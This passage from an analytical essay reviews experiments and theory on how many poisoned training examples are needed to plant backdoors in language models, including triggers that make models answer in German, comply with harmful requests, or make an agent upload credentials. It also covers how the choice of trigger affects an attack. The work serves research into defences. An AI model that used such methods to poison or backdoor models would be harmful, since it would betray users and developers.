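Souly and colleagues came closer to answering that when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The clean examples were English questions with English answers. In the poisoned examples, the question ended with the trigger and the answer was in German. In this test, the number of clean examples that most resemble the poison did grow with the dataset, from about 1,000 to about 100,000. At all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That range is wide because results near the threshold varied from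 run to run, and at 100,000 examples they ran most settings only once.

They also repeated the harmful-request attack on GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack needed more poisoned examples than it did on Llama, but the number again depended little on the amount of clean data. OpenAI does not publish how its service fine-tunes models, so they could not say why the numbers differed.

### How good are the fitted formulas?

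Souly and colleagues summarized these experiments with formulas, which they found by symbolic regression. In this method a program combines simple operations, such as multiplication, powers and logarithms, and searches for a short formula that fits the data. For Llama it produced

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, *n* is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The exponent is 0.86 multiplied by itself β times, with a minus sign in front. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, which brings the power of *n* closer to 1 and the success rate closer to its maximum.

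To find how many poisoned examples give a success rate of 80%, set the formula equal to 0.8 and take logarithms:

0.86^β × ln *n* = ln(0.86 / 0.8) = 0.0723.

For *n* = 1,000, ln *n* is 6.91, so 0.86^β must be 0.0105 and β is about 30. For *n* = 100,000, β is about 34. β depends on the number of clean examples only through the logarithm of its logarithm, so this hundredfold increase in clean examples requires fewer than four more poisoned examples.

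The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is

ASR = (2 / *n*)^(0.9^β).

The same steps give about 32 poisoned examples at *n* = 1,000 and 37 at *n* = 100,000. The table compares both formulas with the number an attacker would need if the required fraction stayed at 3%.

| Training examples | Llama formula | GPT-3.5-turbo formula | Fixed fraction of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
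| 10,000 | 32 | 35 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 | 3,000 |

The GPT-3.5-turbo column does not match the experiments, which needed 50 to 90 examples. At 50 examples the formula already gives a success rate of 95% to 97%. Rounding may explain the mismatch, because Souly and colleagues print the constant 0.9 to one digit, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. With 0.94, the formula would give 54 examples at *n* = 1,000 and 63 at *n* = 100,000, which agrees with the experiments.

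The Llama formula has a different problem, which rounding can't fix. It never gives a success rate above 86%, however many poisoned examples there are. But when Souly and colleagues picked one poisoned Llama model at random for a separate test, it complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger, after training on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000. Without the leading 0.86, the formula would give 23 and 26 examples instead of 30 and 34.

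For Pythia the formula has no *n* at all:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β).

It reaches 80% at β = 3.2. Souly and colleagues describe β as the number of poisoned samples, but three examples did not plant this backdoor. The figure makes sense if β counts batches here, since 3.2 batches are about 3,300 examples and the success rate was high after four fully poisoned batches.

The fact that *n* appears in the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo formulas is also weak evidence that dataset size matters slightly, because Souly and colleagues instructed the program to look for a formula that included it. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. The formulas fairly describe how little the number of poisoned examples needed changed between datasets of 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They are not reliable enough to estimate how many an attacker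 needs, and there is no good reason to extend them to datasets of billions.

### A test that varied both numbers

Later work on poisoning often leaves the question open because it varies only one quantity. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so changing the poisoned fraction also changed the count. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) covers four model sizes and sets the poison as a probability per token, but it measures how much worse the models become on clean text, a different kind of harm from a backdoor.

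In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Their attacker fine-tunes an agent, a model that can run commands on the user's computer, and publishes it for others to download. They generated conversations in which the agent completes software tasks, and made two copies of each. The clean copy has a date before 2026, while the poisoned copy has a date in 2026 and an added command that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker.

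They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent ran the extra command on at least 90% of requests dated 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and above.

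Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the fraction does not. To support this, they also group the runs by fraction:

| Poisoned fraction | Runs | Runs that installed the backdoor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

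The share mostly rises with the fraction, except for a dip between 35% and 45%. They conclude from the dip that there is no steady trend, but this is too strong, because chance could easily produce such a dip with 17 runs. Some rise is inevitable, since the number of clean examples varied only fourfold and most runs with a high fraction also had a high poison count.

Two groups of runs give better evidence. The runs with under 750 poisoned examples show that a large fraction cannot make up for a small count. Two runs installed the backdoor even though less than 25% of their training examples were poisoned. Given the numbers of clean examples that Pallakonda and colleagues used, those two runs must have had at most about 1,060 poisoned examples and at least 2,386 clean ones. If the number of poisoned examples needed grew in proportion to the clean data, it would have risen from at least 750,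 with 795 clean examples, to more than 2,200 in those two runs.

The runs with more clean data also trained for more steps, which weakens the comparison. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 32, so a run with 750 poisoned examples took about 97 steps with 795 clean examples and 246 steps with 3,181. The extra steps may have helped the model learn the backdoor and hidden some of the effect of dilution.

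There was also no sharp threshold above 750. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, changing only the random seed. The attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%, though the training losses were almost the same. Any single number for the required count is therefore a rough midpoint, and the researchers decline to estimate the probability of success in each setting from four runs.

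### Does the fraction decide whether the backdoor stays hidden?

A backdoor that fires without its trigger is easy to notice. Of the 63 runs in which the backdoor was present, 38 kept it hidden, meaning that the agent ran the extra command on no more than 2% of requests with earlier dates. The backdoor stayed hidden in 31 of the 36 runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but in only 7 of the 27 where they did. Pallakonda and colleagues infer that an attacker has to keep the poisoned fraction at or below one half to keep the backdoor hidden, in which case the fraction would matter after all.

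Their results by number of clean examples suggest another reading.

| Clean examples | Runs that installed the backdoor | Runs in which it stayed hidden | Median rate of firing without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With at least 1,988 clean examples, the backdoor stayed hidden in 34 of 35 runs. With fewer, it stayed hidden in 4 of 28. Splitting the runs by number of clean examples leaves five exceptions, while splitting them by fraction leaves twelve, so the number of clean examples may matter more than the balance between clean and poisoned ones. However, the 1,988 threshold was chosen after seeing the results, which makes the split look more accurate than it would otherwise, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations.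 A model may need some minimum number of clean examples to learn when not to misbehave, much as it needs a minimum number of poisoned ones to learn the misbehavior.

### When more clean data helps the attacker

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe settings in which clean data lowers the required count, rather than raising it a little or leaving it unchanged. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, but a fresh copy of the same model can pick up traits from training on such data, an effect called subliminal learning.

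When they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added up to 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. Adding all 100,000 cut the poisoned fraction from 100% to under 5%, yet the model answered in German for 72% of questions that mentioned Michael, and it still answered everyone else in English.

Longer training does not explain this. Trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, the model still produced no German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its answers were in German. If an attack succeeds when at least half the answers are in German, *k\** (defined in the first section) was above 100,000 without clean data and no more than 5,000 with 100,000 clean lists.

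Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in settings without subliminal learning. In one, they trained a model to give a user called Michael outdated bird names from an 1838 book, then tested whether it would adopt a 19th-century manner with him on other subjects. It did so in 8.1% of its answers when trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, and in 71.9% when they added 20,000 modern bird names for other users. In another, they trained a small image classifier on 500 digits that had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labeled 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch raised its error on other patched digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

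In their explanation, the poisoned data alone does not establish what causes the unusual behavior. If every request for a bird name comes from Michael, the model can link the old-fashioned answers to either the subject or the name, and they argue that training favors the subject. Clean examples on the same subject without the name rule out the subject as the cause, so the model links the behavior to the trigger.

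Clean data did not remove the need for a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the bird-name experiment with Google's Gemma model, the 19th-century manner appeared in 77.3% of answers to Michael with 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, it appeared in 7.7%. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The success rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned.

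This works only if the clean data resembles the poison. Unrelated instructions did not produce the effect on their own, and adding them to a mixture weakened the backdoor without eliminating it. Most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any particular poisoned document, so the extra text in a larger corpus is unlikely to help an attacker as much as the extra number lists did. A developer who fine-tunes on many clean examples of one narrow task is at greater risk, because those examples may teach the model to associate the attacker's behavior with the trigger.

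## Why can a few documents succeed when theory says a tiny fraction does little harm?

In the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Using that fraction as the noise rate η gives a malicious-noise floor, η/(1 − η), of 1.6 errors per million inputs. The 13-billion-parameter model still produced gibberish when its input contained the trigger. These results are compatible because the floor measures errors across all inputs, while the gibberish was a response to inputs containing the trigger.

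Harm in the theory and success in an attack are measured differently. Diochnos defines the risk of a rule as the chance that it mislabels an example from an honest source, and uses a separate term, disagreement rate, for examples that somebody may have tampered with. The malicious-noise theorems bound the risk, so each kind of input counts only in proportion to how often honest sources produce it, and an input they never produce doesn't count.

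A spam filter could judge all genuine mail correctly but also accept any message containing the string "qzxv71". If no honest sender ever types that string, the filter's risk is zero, so no theorem about risk rules it out. But a spammer who knows the string gets through every time, so the attack success rate is 100%.

The theorems guarantee less about language models than one might infer from the figure of 1.6 per million. Bad examples can make a learner get at most *k* of its clean training examples wrong, but extending that guarantee to fresh examples takes a sample much larger than the VC dimension of the class. A model with billions of parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, doesn't have a sample that large. Experiments are therefore needed to show that 250 documents do not harm ordinary performance. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models behaved normally without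 the trigger, but in their pretraining experiments they tested each model on only 300 prompts. Even with no failures, that test would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Checking a figure of 1.6 per million would take millions of prompts.

### Competing for the same inputs

The theorem can also be turned into a statement about one kind of input. Suppose a share *p* of the *n* clean examples has some feature, such as a particular word. The learner's error on clean data is at most about *k*/*n*, but nothing stops all of those errors from falling on inputs with the feature. The error rate among them can then be as high as

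(*k*/*n*) / *p* = *k* / (*pn*).

The limit on a learner's error rate for inputs with a given feature is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean examples that have the feature. A corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million clean documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A word found in 1% of them occurs in 2.6 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents can make the learner wrong on at most 0.01% of inputs containing that word. The limit rises to 96% for a word found in one document per million, or 260 documents, and there is no limit for a word found in none.

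This is the rule from the invoice example, where the adversary had to match the genuine invoices one for one. If a trigger never appears in clean text, the attacker has no clean examples to match, just as with a word that SpamBayes had never seen.

A toy calculation, not taken from the published studies, illustrates what happens as the corpus grows. When the trigger appears in a prompt, a simple learner picks at random one of the training documents that contained the trigger and copies what came next there. If *k* poisoned documents and *c* clean ones contain the trigger, the learner produces the attacker's output with probability *k*/(*k* + *c*). The table assumes 250 poisoned documents and clean documents of 1,000 tokens.

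| Clean documents that contain the trigger | Follows the attacker, 12-billion-token corpus | Follows the attacker, 260-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.5% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 68% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

At one document per million, the trigger occurs in 12 clean documents of the smaller corpus and 260 of the larger. An attacker who wants the learner to comply 90% of the time needs nine poisoned documents for each clean one, or 108 for the smaller corpus and 2,340 for the larger. For any trigger with a steady natural rate, the required count therefore grows in proportion to the corpus, as the older theory predicts. The count stays constant only in the top row, but the attacker can choose a trigger that falls in that row.

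If a trigger never appeared in the clean data, the counting learner would obey it after a single poisoned document, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 100 were not enough. The calculation explains why the required count doesn't grow, but not why it is in the hundreds.

It also treats a trigger as either present or absent, while a real model may treat similar strings alike. For example, Souly and colleagues' trigger resembles the command sudo, which is common in technical writing. If that resemblance were enough for clean text to compete with the poison, the backdoor should have weakened in the larger corpora, but it didn't. This mildly supports the account, though one string is a weak test.

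### Room for an extra rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a similar result for a much wider range of learners. The attacker chooses a patch, meaning a change to an input that doesn't change its true label, such as a special character added to a spam email. The attacker then patches *m* random examples of one class, gives them the opposite label and adds them to the training set. The learner picks any rule available to it that fits the whole training set, clean and poisoned. The attack succeeds if, for every size of the clean set, the chosen rule has probability at least 1 − δ of giving the attacker's label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new patched inputs.

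Whether an attack can succeed depends on what they call memorization capacity. It is the number of separate sets of inputs that some rule in the class could label in any way whatever while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. If the capacity is at least one for the sets that a patch can produce, the attacker can succeed with a number of poisoned examples of the order of

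*m* ≈ (*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where *d* is the VC dimension. The size of the clean set does not appear in the formula. For *d* = 10, a success rate of 90% and 95% confidence, it gives 130, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open, and the answer is the same for ten thousand clean examples and ten billion. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned fraction can therefore be vanishingly small, provided the quantity is large enough.

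Spare capacity guarantees that at least one rule fits the clean and poisoned examples together, so the learner will end up with a rule that fits all the poisoned ones. By standard PAC learning theory, any rule in the class that fits enough random examples of some kind will also be right about most further examples of that kind. Here the examples are patched inputs carrying the attacker's label. Extra clean data can eliminate some of the rules the learner might have picked, but every remaining rule still gives most patched inputs the attacker's label.

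If an email filter has one weight for each of 10,000 words and genuine mail uses only 9,999 of them, clean data don't constrain the last weight, so the attacker's emails can set it freely. The attacker doesn't need to know which word is unused. Manoj and Blum show that when a linear classifier has many more dimensions than the clean data occupy, and the clean classes are well separated, a patch in a random direction works with high probability. Choosing a random string of characters as a trigger is roughly equivalent.

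They also prove the converse, that no backdoor can succeed in their sense if memorization capacity is zero. Their example is a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary through a fixed point, with clean data spread over the whole space. Suppose the clean points cover a disc evenly and the boundary passes through the centre. Turning it by 18 degrees mislabels 10% of the clean points, so a learner that minimises its mistakes will turn it that far only if doing so corrects its errors on more than 0.1*n* poisoned points. This attacker therefore needs a fixed fraction of the data, as did an attacker against the detector that Kloft and Laskov studied.

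A learner can have spare capacity even when clean data covers every region of the input space. Manoj and Blum consider rules on the interval from 0 to 1 that switch between two labels a limited number of times, with clean data spread evenly over the interval. If the true rule needs only a few switches and the learner allows more, the learner can use two of the extra switches to mislabel a single point. A single point has probability zero, so the error on clean data doesn't change. For a language model, clean data also leaves most inputs uncovered, because the input can be any string and almost no long string has ever been written.

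The theorem explains only one finding from the 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, that a model of a given size needs about as many poisoned documents with double the text as with half. It does not explain why the count stayed flat from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The VC dimension of a neural network generally rises with its number of parameters, so the sufficient number of poisoned examples rises too. For a model with billions of parameters, that number exceeds the number of documents in the corpus. Under Chinchilla-optimal training, parameters and text grow together, so the sufficient number would even grow roughly in proportion to the corpus. The experiments are still consistent with the theorem, because it gives a number of examples that is enough, and fewer may also succeed.

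Manoj and Blum's theorem also assumes that the learner fits every training example perfectly. But pretraining typically goes through the text about once and leaves plenty of error, so a model may learn little from a poisoned document.

### An attacker with one target

A backdoor attacker changes the input at test time. An attacker who can't do that may still want the model to answer one unmodified question incorrectly, and in that case the theory leads to a different conclusion about small poison counts.

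In the malicious-noise model, the adversary does not know which input will be tested. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) lets the adversary see the test input first and then replace up to *b* of the *m* training examples. It shows that if *b* grows more slowly than *m*, for instance like √*m*, any class that is learnable without an attack remains learnable with one. If *b* is a fixed share of *m*, the adversary can in some cases drive the expected error to one.

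The result covers a constant count such as 250 documents in a large enough corpus, but it shows only that some learner can resist the attack, and the proofs build learners quite unlike a language model. One of them trains on only √(*m*/*b*) examples, chosen at random. For 260 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, it keeps about 1,020, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 0.1%. This defence works well for a simple classifier that can learn its task from 1,020 examples, but a language model trained on so few documents would be useless.

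Gao and colleagues' other learner splits the data into blocks, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. In its basic form, where the attacker cannot reorder the data, replacing one example affects only one block and so changes at most one vote. If 900 of 1,000 models give one answer and 100 give another, the attacker must replace at least 400 examples to produce a tie. The same arithmetic applies when the input contains a trigger, so such a learner would resist some backdoors too. Ordinary pretraining trains a single model on all the documents and does not cap the influence of any one of them.

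Gao and colleagues also attacked several standard classifiers on real data. The more accurate methods, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways of restraining a model, did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that models which in some sense memorise their data may be easier to fool at a chosen point. This explanation fits Manoj and Blum's idea of spare capacity, but it is a guess.

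*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when some rule in the class is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to *d*η, where *d* is the VC dimension and η is the corrupted share of the training data. The lower bound on error under malicious noise has no factor of *d*.

Extending the spam example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose genuine mail includes 100 kinds of message, each making up 0.5% of all mail, and learning the right label for one kind doesn't help the learner label the others. An adversary who can replace 0.5% of the training data can relabel every copy of any one kind. Without knowing the test message, the adversary has to pick one kind, or confuse the learner about two by relabeling half of each, so the attack damages at most 1% of mail. An adversary who knows the message can always relabel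 the right kind, so all 100 kinds, which make up half of all mail, are vulnerable.

With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the corrupted share η is about one in a million. Once the VC dimension *d* passes roughly a million, *d*η exceeds 1 and the bound excludes nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a few poisoned documents could make a large model fail on many ordinary inputs. In practice that seems unlikely for most of those inputs, since the worst case needs a distribution chosen to suit the attacker. The theorem's vulnerable share also covers only genuine inputs, and both papers treat backdoors separately, as poisoning combined with an attack at test time.

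### Ordinary words as triggers

If the required number of poisoned documents grows because they compete with clean data, naturally occurring triggers should be harder to plant than invented ones. Some experiments support this. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) poisoned 5% of a set of film reviews, using as triggers the words "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous", listed here from most to least common in the data. The backdoor worked notably better with rarer words. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe computer code in words, planted a backdoor with 20 poisoned samples in a set of 454,000, and rare or unseen tokens gave higher attack success rates. Its proposed explanation, which is close to the competition argument, is that a rare token appears in few clean samples, so the model has little else to associate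 it with. Fu and colleagues' result is also consistent with this, since "SUDO" worked far better as a trigger than "What do you think?"

*SteganoBackdoor* (2025) found instead that attack success was largely insensitive to how rare the trigger was, and that rarity mattered in earlier methods mainly because defences caught the rarer triggers more easily. The two findings are compatible if the attacker had enough poison to outweigh the clean uses of even the most common trigger. In the toy calculation, 250 documents are enough in the smaller corpus, where making the trigger ten times more common lowers the result only from 99.5% to 95%. I would not put much weight on this explanation, because it could excuse almost any null result. A test with fewer poisoned examples, close to the point where the attack starts to fail, would be more informative.

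Only the whole pattern has to be rare, and common words can combine to form a rare pattern. If three words each appeared independently in 1% of documents, all three would appear together in one document per million. Real words are not independent, so the true figure could be far higher or lower, but an attacker can check it by searching a public corpus.

Clean data can sometimes weaken a backdoor without containing the trigger. In the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, where the trigger was the ordinary name Michael, adding number lists written for other users first strengthened the backdoor. When there were few poisoned examples, however, adding too many of these lists weakened it again. The matching argument in its simple form can't explain this, because none of the added lists was addressed to Michael. Presumably the model responds to Michael partly as it would to any user, so training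 on lists for other users also affects how it responds to him. If so, the clean data that matter are those the model processes similarly to the poisoned examples, and we can't count them by searching for a string.

### False claims about familiar facts

A false claim about a well-known fact should be the hardest attack to carry out with a small number of documents. It needs no trigger, because any question on the subject will bring out the claim, but this also means that the many correct statements in the clean corpus count against it. In the toy calculation, if one document in 100,000 states the fact correctly, the corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 2,600 correct statements. If an attacker added 250 false ones, the counting learner would repeat the false claim 9% of the time.

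Experiments show that false claims can get into models, but mostly under different conditions from these. Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs with 0.1% of the tokens, but they tested lower rates only for the gibberish backdoor, so they did not establish a minimum for beliefs. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false posts collected from Facebook and found effects on any answer about the topic. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of continued pretraining, models at an early stage of poisoning gave coherent justifications for a false fact. With more poison they could still produce the fact, but their writing became repetitive and lost its logical structure. A model in continued pretraining has already been trained on the correct statements and now receives the false ones in concentrated form, which is much easier for the attacker than scattering them through one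 corpus.

The most relevant study is by Alber and colleagues, who put false medical information into a popular training dataset for language models (summarized on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* reports that misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to write medically harmful text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts and no change in scores on standard language benchmarks.

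A share of 0.001% appears to have done real harm, but it is about six times the share that the 250 documents held in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, and a rise of 4.8% is modest compared with a backdoor that fires on most prompts. We would expect both if correct medical text were counteracting the poison.

Under the rescaled theorem, a poisoned share of 0.00001 can raise the error rate on a topic by 4.8 percentage points only if the topic makes up at most 0.00001/0.048, or about 0.02%, of clean text. A narrow medical subject could easily be that small. Harm on such a subject would barely affect a general benchmark, which would explain the unchanged scores. This check is rough because the theorem is about classifiers, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* doesn't make clear whether 4.8% means percentage points or a relative increase.

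Alber and colleagues also report their medical misinformation result as a fraction, and that figure alone doesn't establish whether the fraction was what mattered. Thousands of pages describe what aspirin does, but only a handful may discuss a rare drug interaction, so a few false documents might make up most of the training text about that interaction. Under the matching argument, the number of false documents needed should grow with the corpus for aspirin but hardly at all for the interaction, unless the larger corpus includes new pages about it.

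Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would test this directly. It would repeat Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs with triggers that are absent from the clean text, triggers that occur in it at known rates, and false claims about facts that the corpus covers to different degrees. If the account given here is right, 250 poisoned documents should keep working at every corpus size for the absent triggers. For a trigger found in one clean document per million, they should work in the 12-billion-token corpus but begin to fail before the corpus reaches 260 billion tokens. If they worked equally well for both kinds of trigger at the largest size, competition with clean data would matter much less than the theory implies.

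## What in training sets the number of poisoned examples needed?

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs barely depends on the size of the corpus, but it varies widely between experiments. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents in pretraining and 50 to 90 examples for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, while Pallakonda and colleagues had no success with fewer than 750. These experiments differ in the model, the behaviour and the training settings, so we can't tell from the totals which of these matters. Souly and colleagues also changed several of the settings one at a time.

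Training processes the data in batches. For each batch, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A poisoned example can influence the model only through the steps whose batches include it, and later steps may undo its effect.

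### Crowded batches

To test the effect of crowding, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point for 100 steps. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, or roughly 100, 250 or 500 of its 1,024 examples.

How often poisoned batches appeared made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. When each poisoned batch held more poisoned examples, the attack took slightly fewer steps but more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and a batch produces only one step even if it holds 500 poisoned examples. They leave this hypothesis for others to test.

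Poisoned documents scattered at random through a large corpus rarely share a batch. If the batches were the size of Pythia's, with 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, a run on 260 billion tokens would take about 124,000 steps, and 250 poisoned documents would arrive about 500 steps apart on average. Nearly every poisoned document would be the only one in its batch, so the main pretraining experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of the number of steps containing them. The GPT-3.5-turbo runs cannot separate them either, because they used a batch size of one.

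The number of training steps that include poison can't be the whole explanation, though. In Pallakonda and colleagues' set-up, a run with 500 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples would take about 230 steps, nearly all of which would include some poison, yet no run with so few poisoned examples installed the backdoor.

### Larger steps

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers multiply its learning rate by a chosen factor. When Souly and colleagues lowered this multiplier from 16 to 1, using 1,000 training examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. When they increased the dataset a hundredfold, the number stayed between 50 and 90.

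When training steps were one-sixteenth as long, the required number of poisoned examples rose 4.5-fold, which is closer to the square root of 16 than to 16. It would have risen 16-fold if only the total distance moved on poisoned examples mattered. The 4.5-fold estimate is rough because Souly and colleagues tried poison counts in increments of ten. Lower learning rates also raised the number for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

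A constant poison count therefore depends on training settings staying roughly constant too, as they did in the fine-tuning tests. A developer who uses a different learning rate for a larger model could raise or lower the required count several-fold without changing the data.

### The order of the data

In the Pythia experiment with three checkpoints, four fully poisoned batches were enough regardless of how much clean text the model had already trained on. Souly and colleagues used the same learning rate at all three checkpoints, the low value reached near the end of training, so that differences in learning rate could not hide an effect of the clean text. When they restored Pythia's original rate at each checkpoint, the attack again took about four batches, though the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier. The learning rate seems to have mattered less here than in GPT-3.5-turbo,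 but each batch held about a thousand poisoned examples, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

For Llama, the attack's success depended heavily on when the poison appeared in fine-tuning. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective, because the model gradually lost the backdoor as it trained on clean data. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples came first. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed if the learning rate fell steadily, because the last updates to the model were tiny. Mixing the poison randomly into the clean data worked best, and it is also the arrangement an outside attacker is most likely to get.

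Souly and colleagues were surprised to find that twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean data. The number needed at the end was also lower after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000, so clean data did raise the required count in this arrangement. They have no good explanation, but suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the model's parameters to a place from which the poisoned behaviour is harder to learn. The Pythia checkpoints showed no such effect, perhaps because all three came from one long run on the same kind of text.

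### A single neuron that learns to detect the trigger

These ablations show what changes the count, but not why clean data matter so little. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory based on a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two clouds of points, one for each class, and each cloud is normally distributed around its centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one cloud, shifts each by a distance α in a chosen direction and relabels them as the other class. That shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. At test time the attacker applies the same shift to a new point, hoping that the classifier will mislabel it.

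The classifier is a single artificial neuron, which gives each input *x* the score

*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*.

The first term is a weighted sum. The second is the square of how far the input lies along a direction *u*, called a feature. The number β sets how strongly the squared feature affects the score, and the sign of the score decides the class.

If training cannot change *u*, the features are frozen. A fixed random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the trigger, so the squared term cannot detect the trigger and the neuron acts as a linear classifier. Poisoned points make up a fraction π of their class and lie a distance α along the trigger, so they change the weight in that direction in proportion to πα. A triggered test point lies the same distance along the trigger, so its score changes in proportion to πα × α = πα². To keep πα² constant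 as π falls, the attacker must increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

If training can turn *u* toward the trigger, the squared term detects the trigger. The poisoned points then have a squared feature proportional to α², so they set β to an amount proportional to πα². A triggered test point has a squared feature of the same size, so its score changes in proportion to πα² × α² = πα⁴. The required trigger strength therefore grows only as π^(−1/4). If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong with frozen features, but only 3.2 times as strong with learned ones.

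The table applies the formulas of Seddik and Seddik for small fractions to a classifier that gets 93% of clean inputs right. It gives the trigger strength, in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger, needed for a 90% attack success rate.

| Poisoned fraction of the class | Strength needed, frozen features | Strength needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
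| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

In both cases the poison changes clean accuracy only by an amount proportional to π², which is negligible for small fractions.

Seddik and Seddik derive the exponent for learned features by assuming that *u* points exactly at the trigger. When they trained *u* by gradient descent instead, it reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible alignment. They also trained ordinary neural networks, which needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned fraction when their features could change, so the difference between frozen and learned features seems real. Their main test of the exponents used image data that are less realistic than actual images, because they sampled the training points from normal distributions fitted to the images.

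### Does the theory explain a constant count?

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly and colleagues. Their theory still predicts that the attack depends on corpus size, but less so for models that learn features. If the clean data grow 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the poisoned fraction falls 20-fold, so the trigger must become 4.5 times as strong with frozen features and 2.1 times as strong with learned ones.

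The gap is wider than that, because Souly and colleagues used the same trigger in every corpus. If α is fixed, πα² and πα⁴ stay constant only when π does, so the attacker needs a fixed fraction of the data whether the features are frozen or learned. Learning features can lower that fraction a great deal, but the number of poisoned examples still grows in proportion to the clean data.

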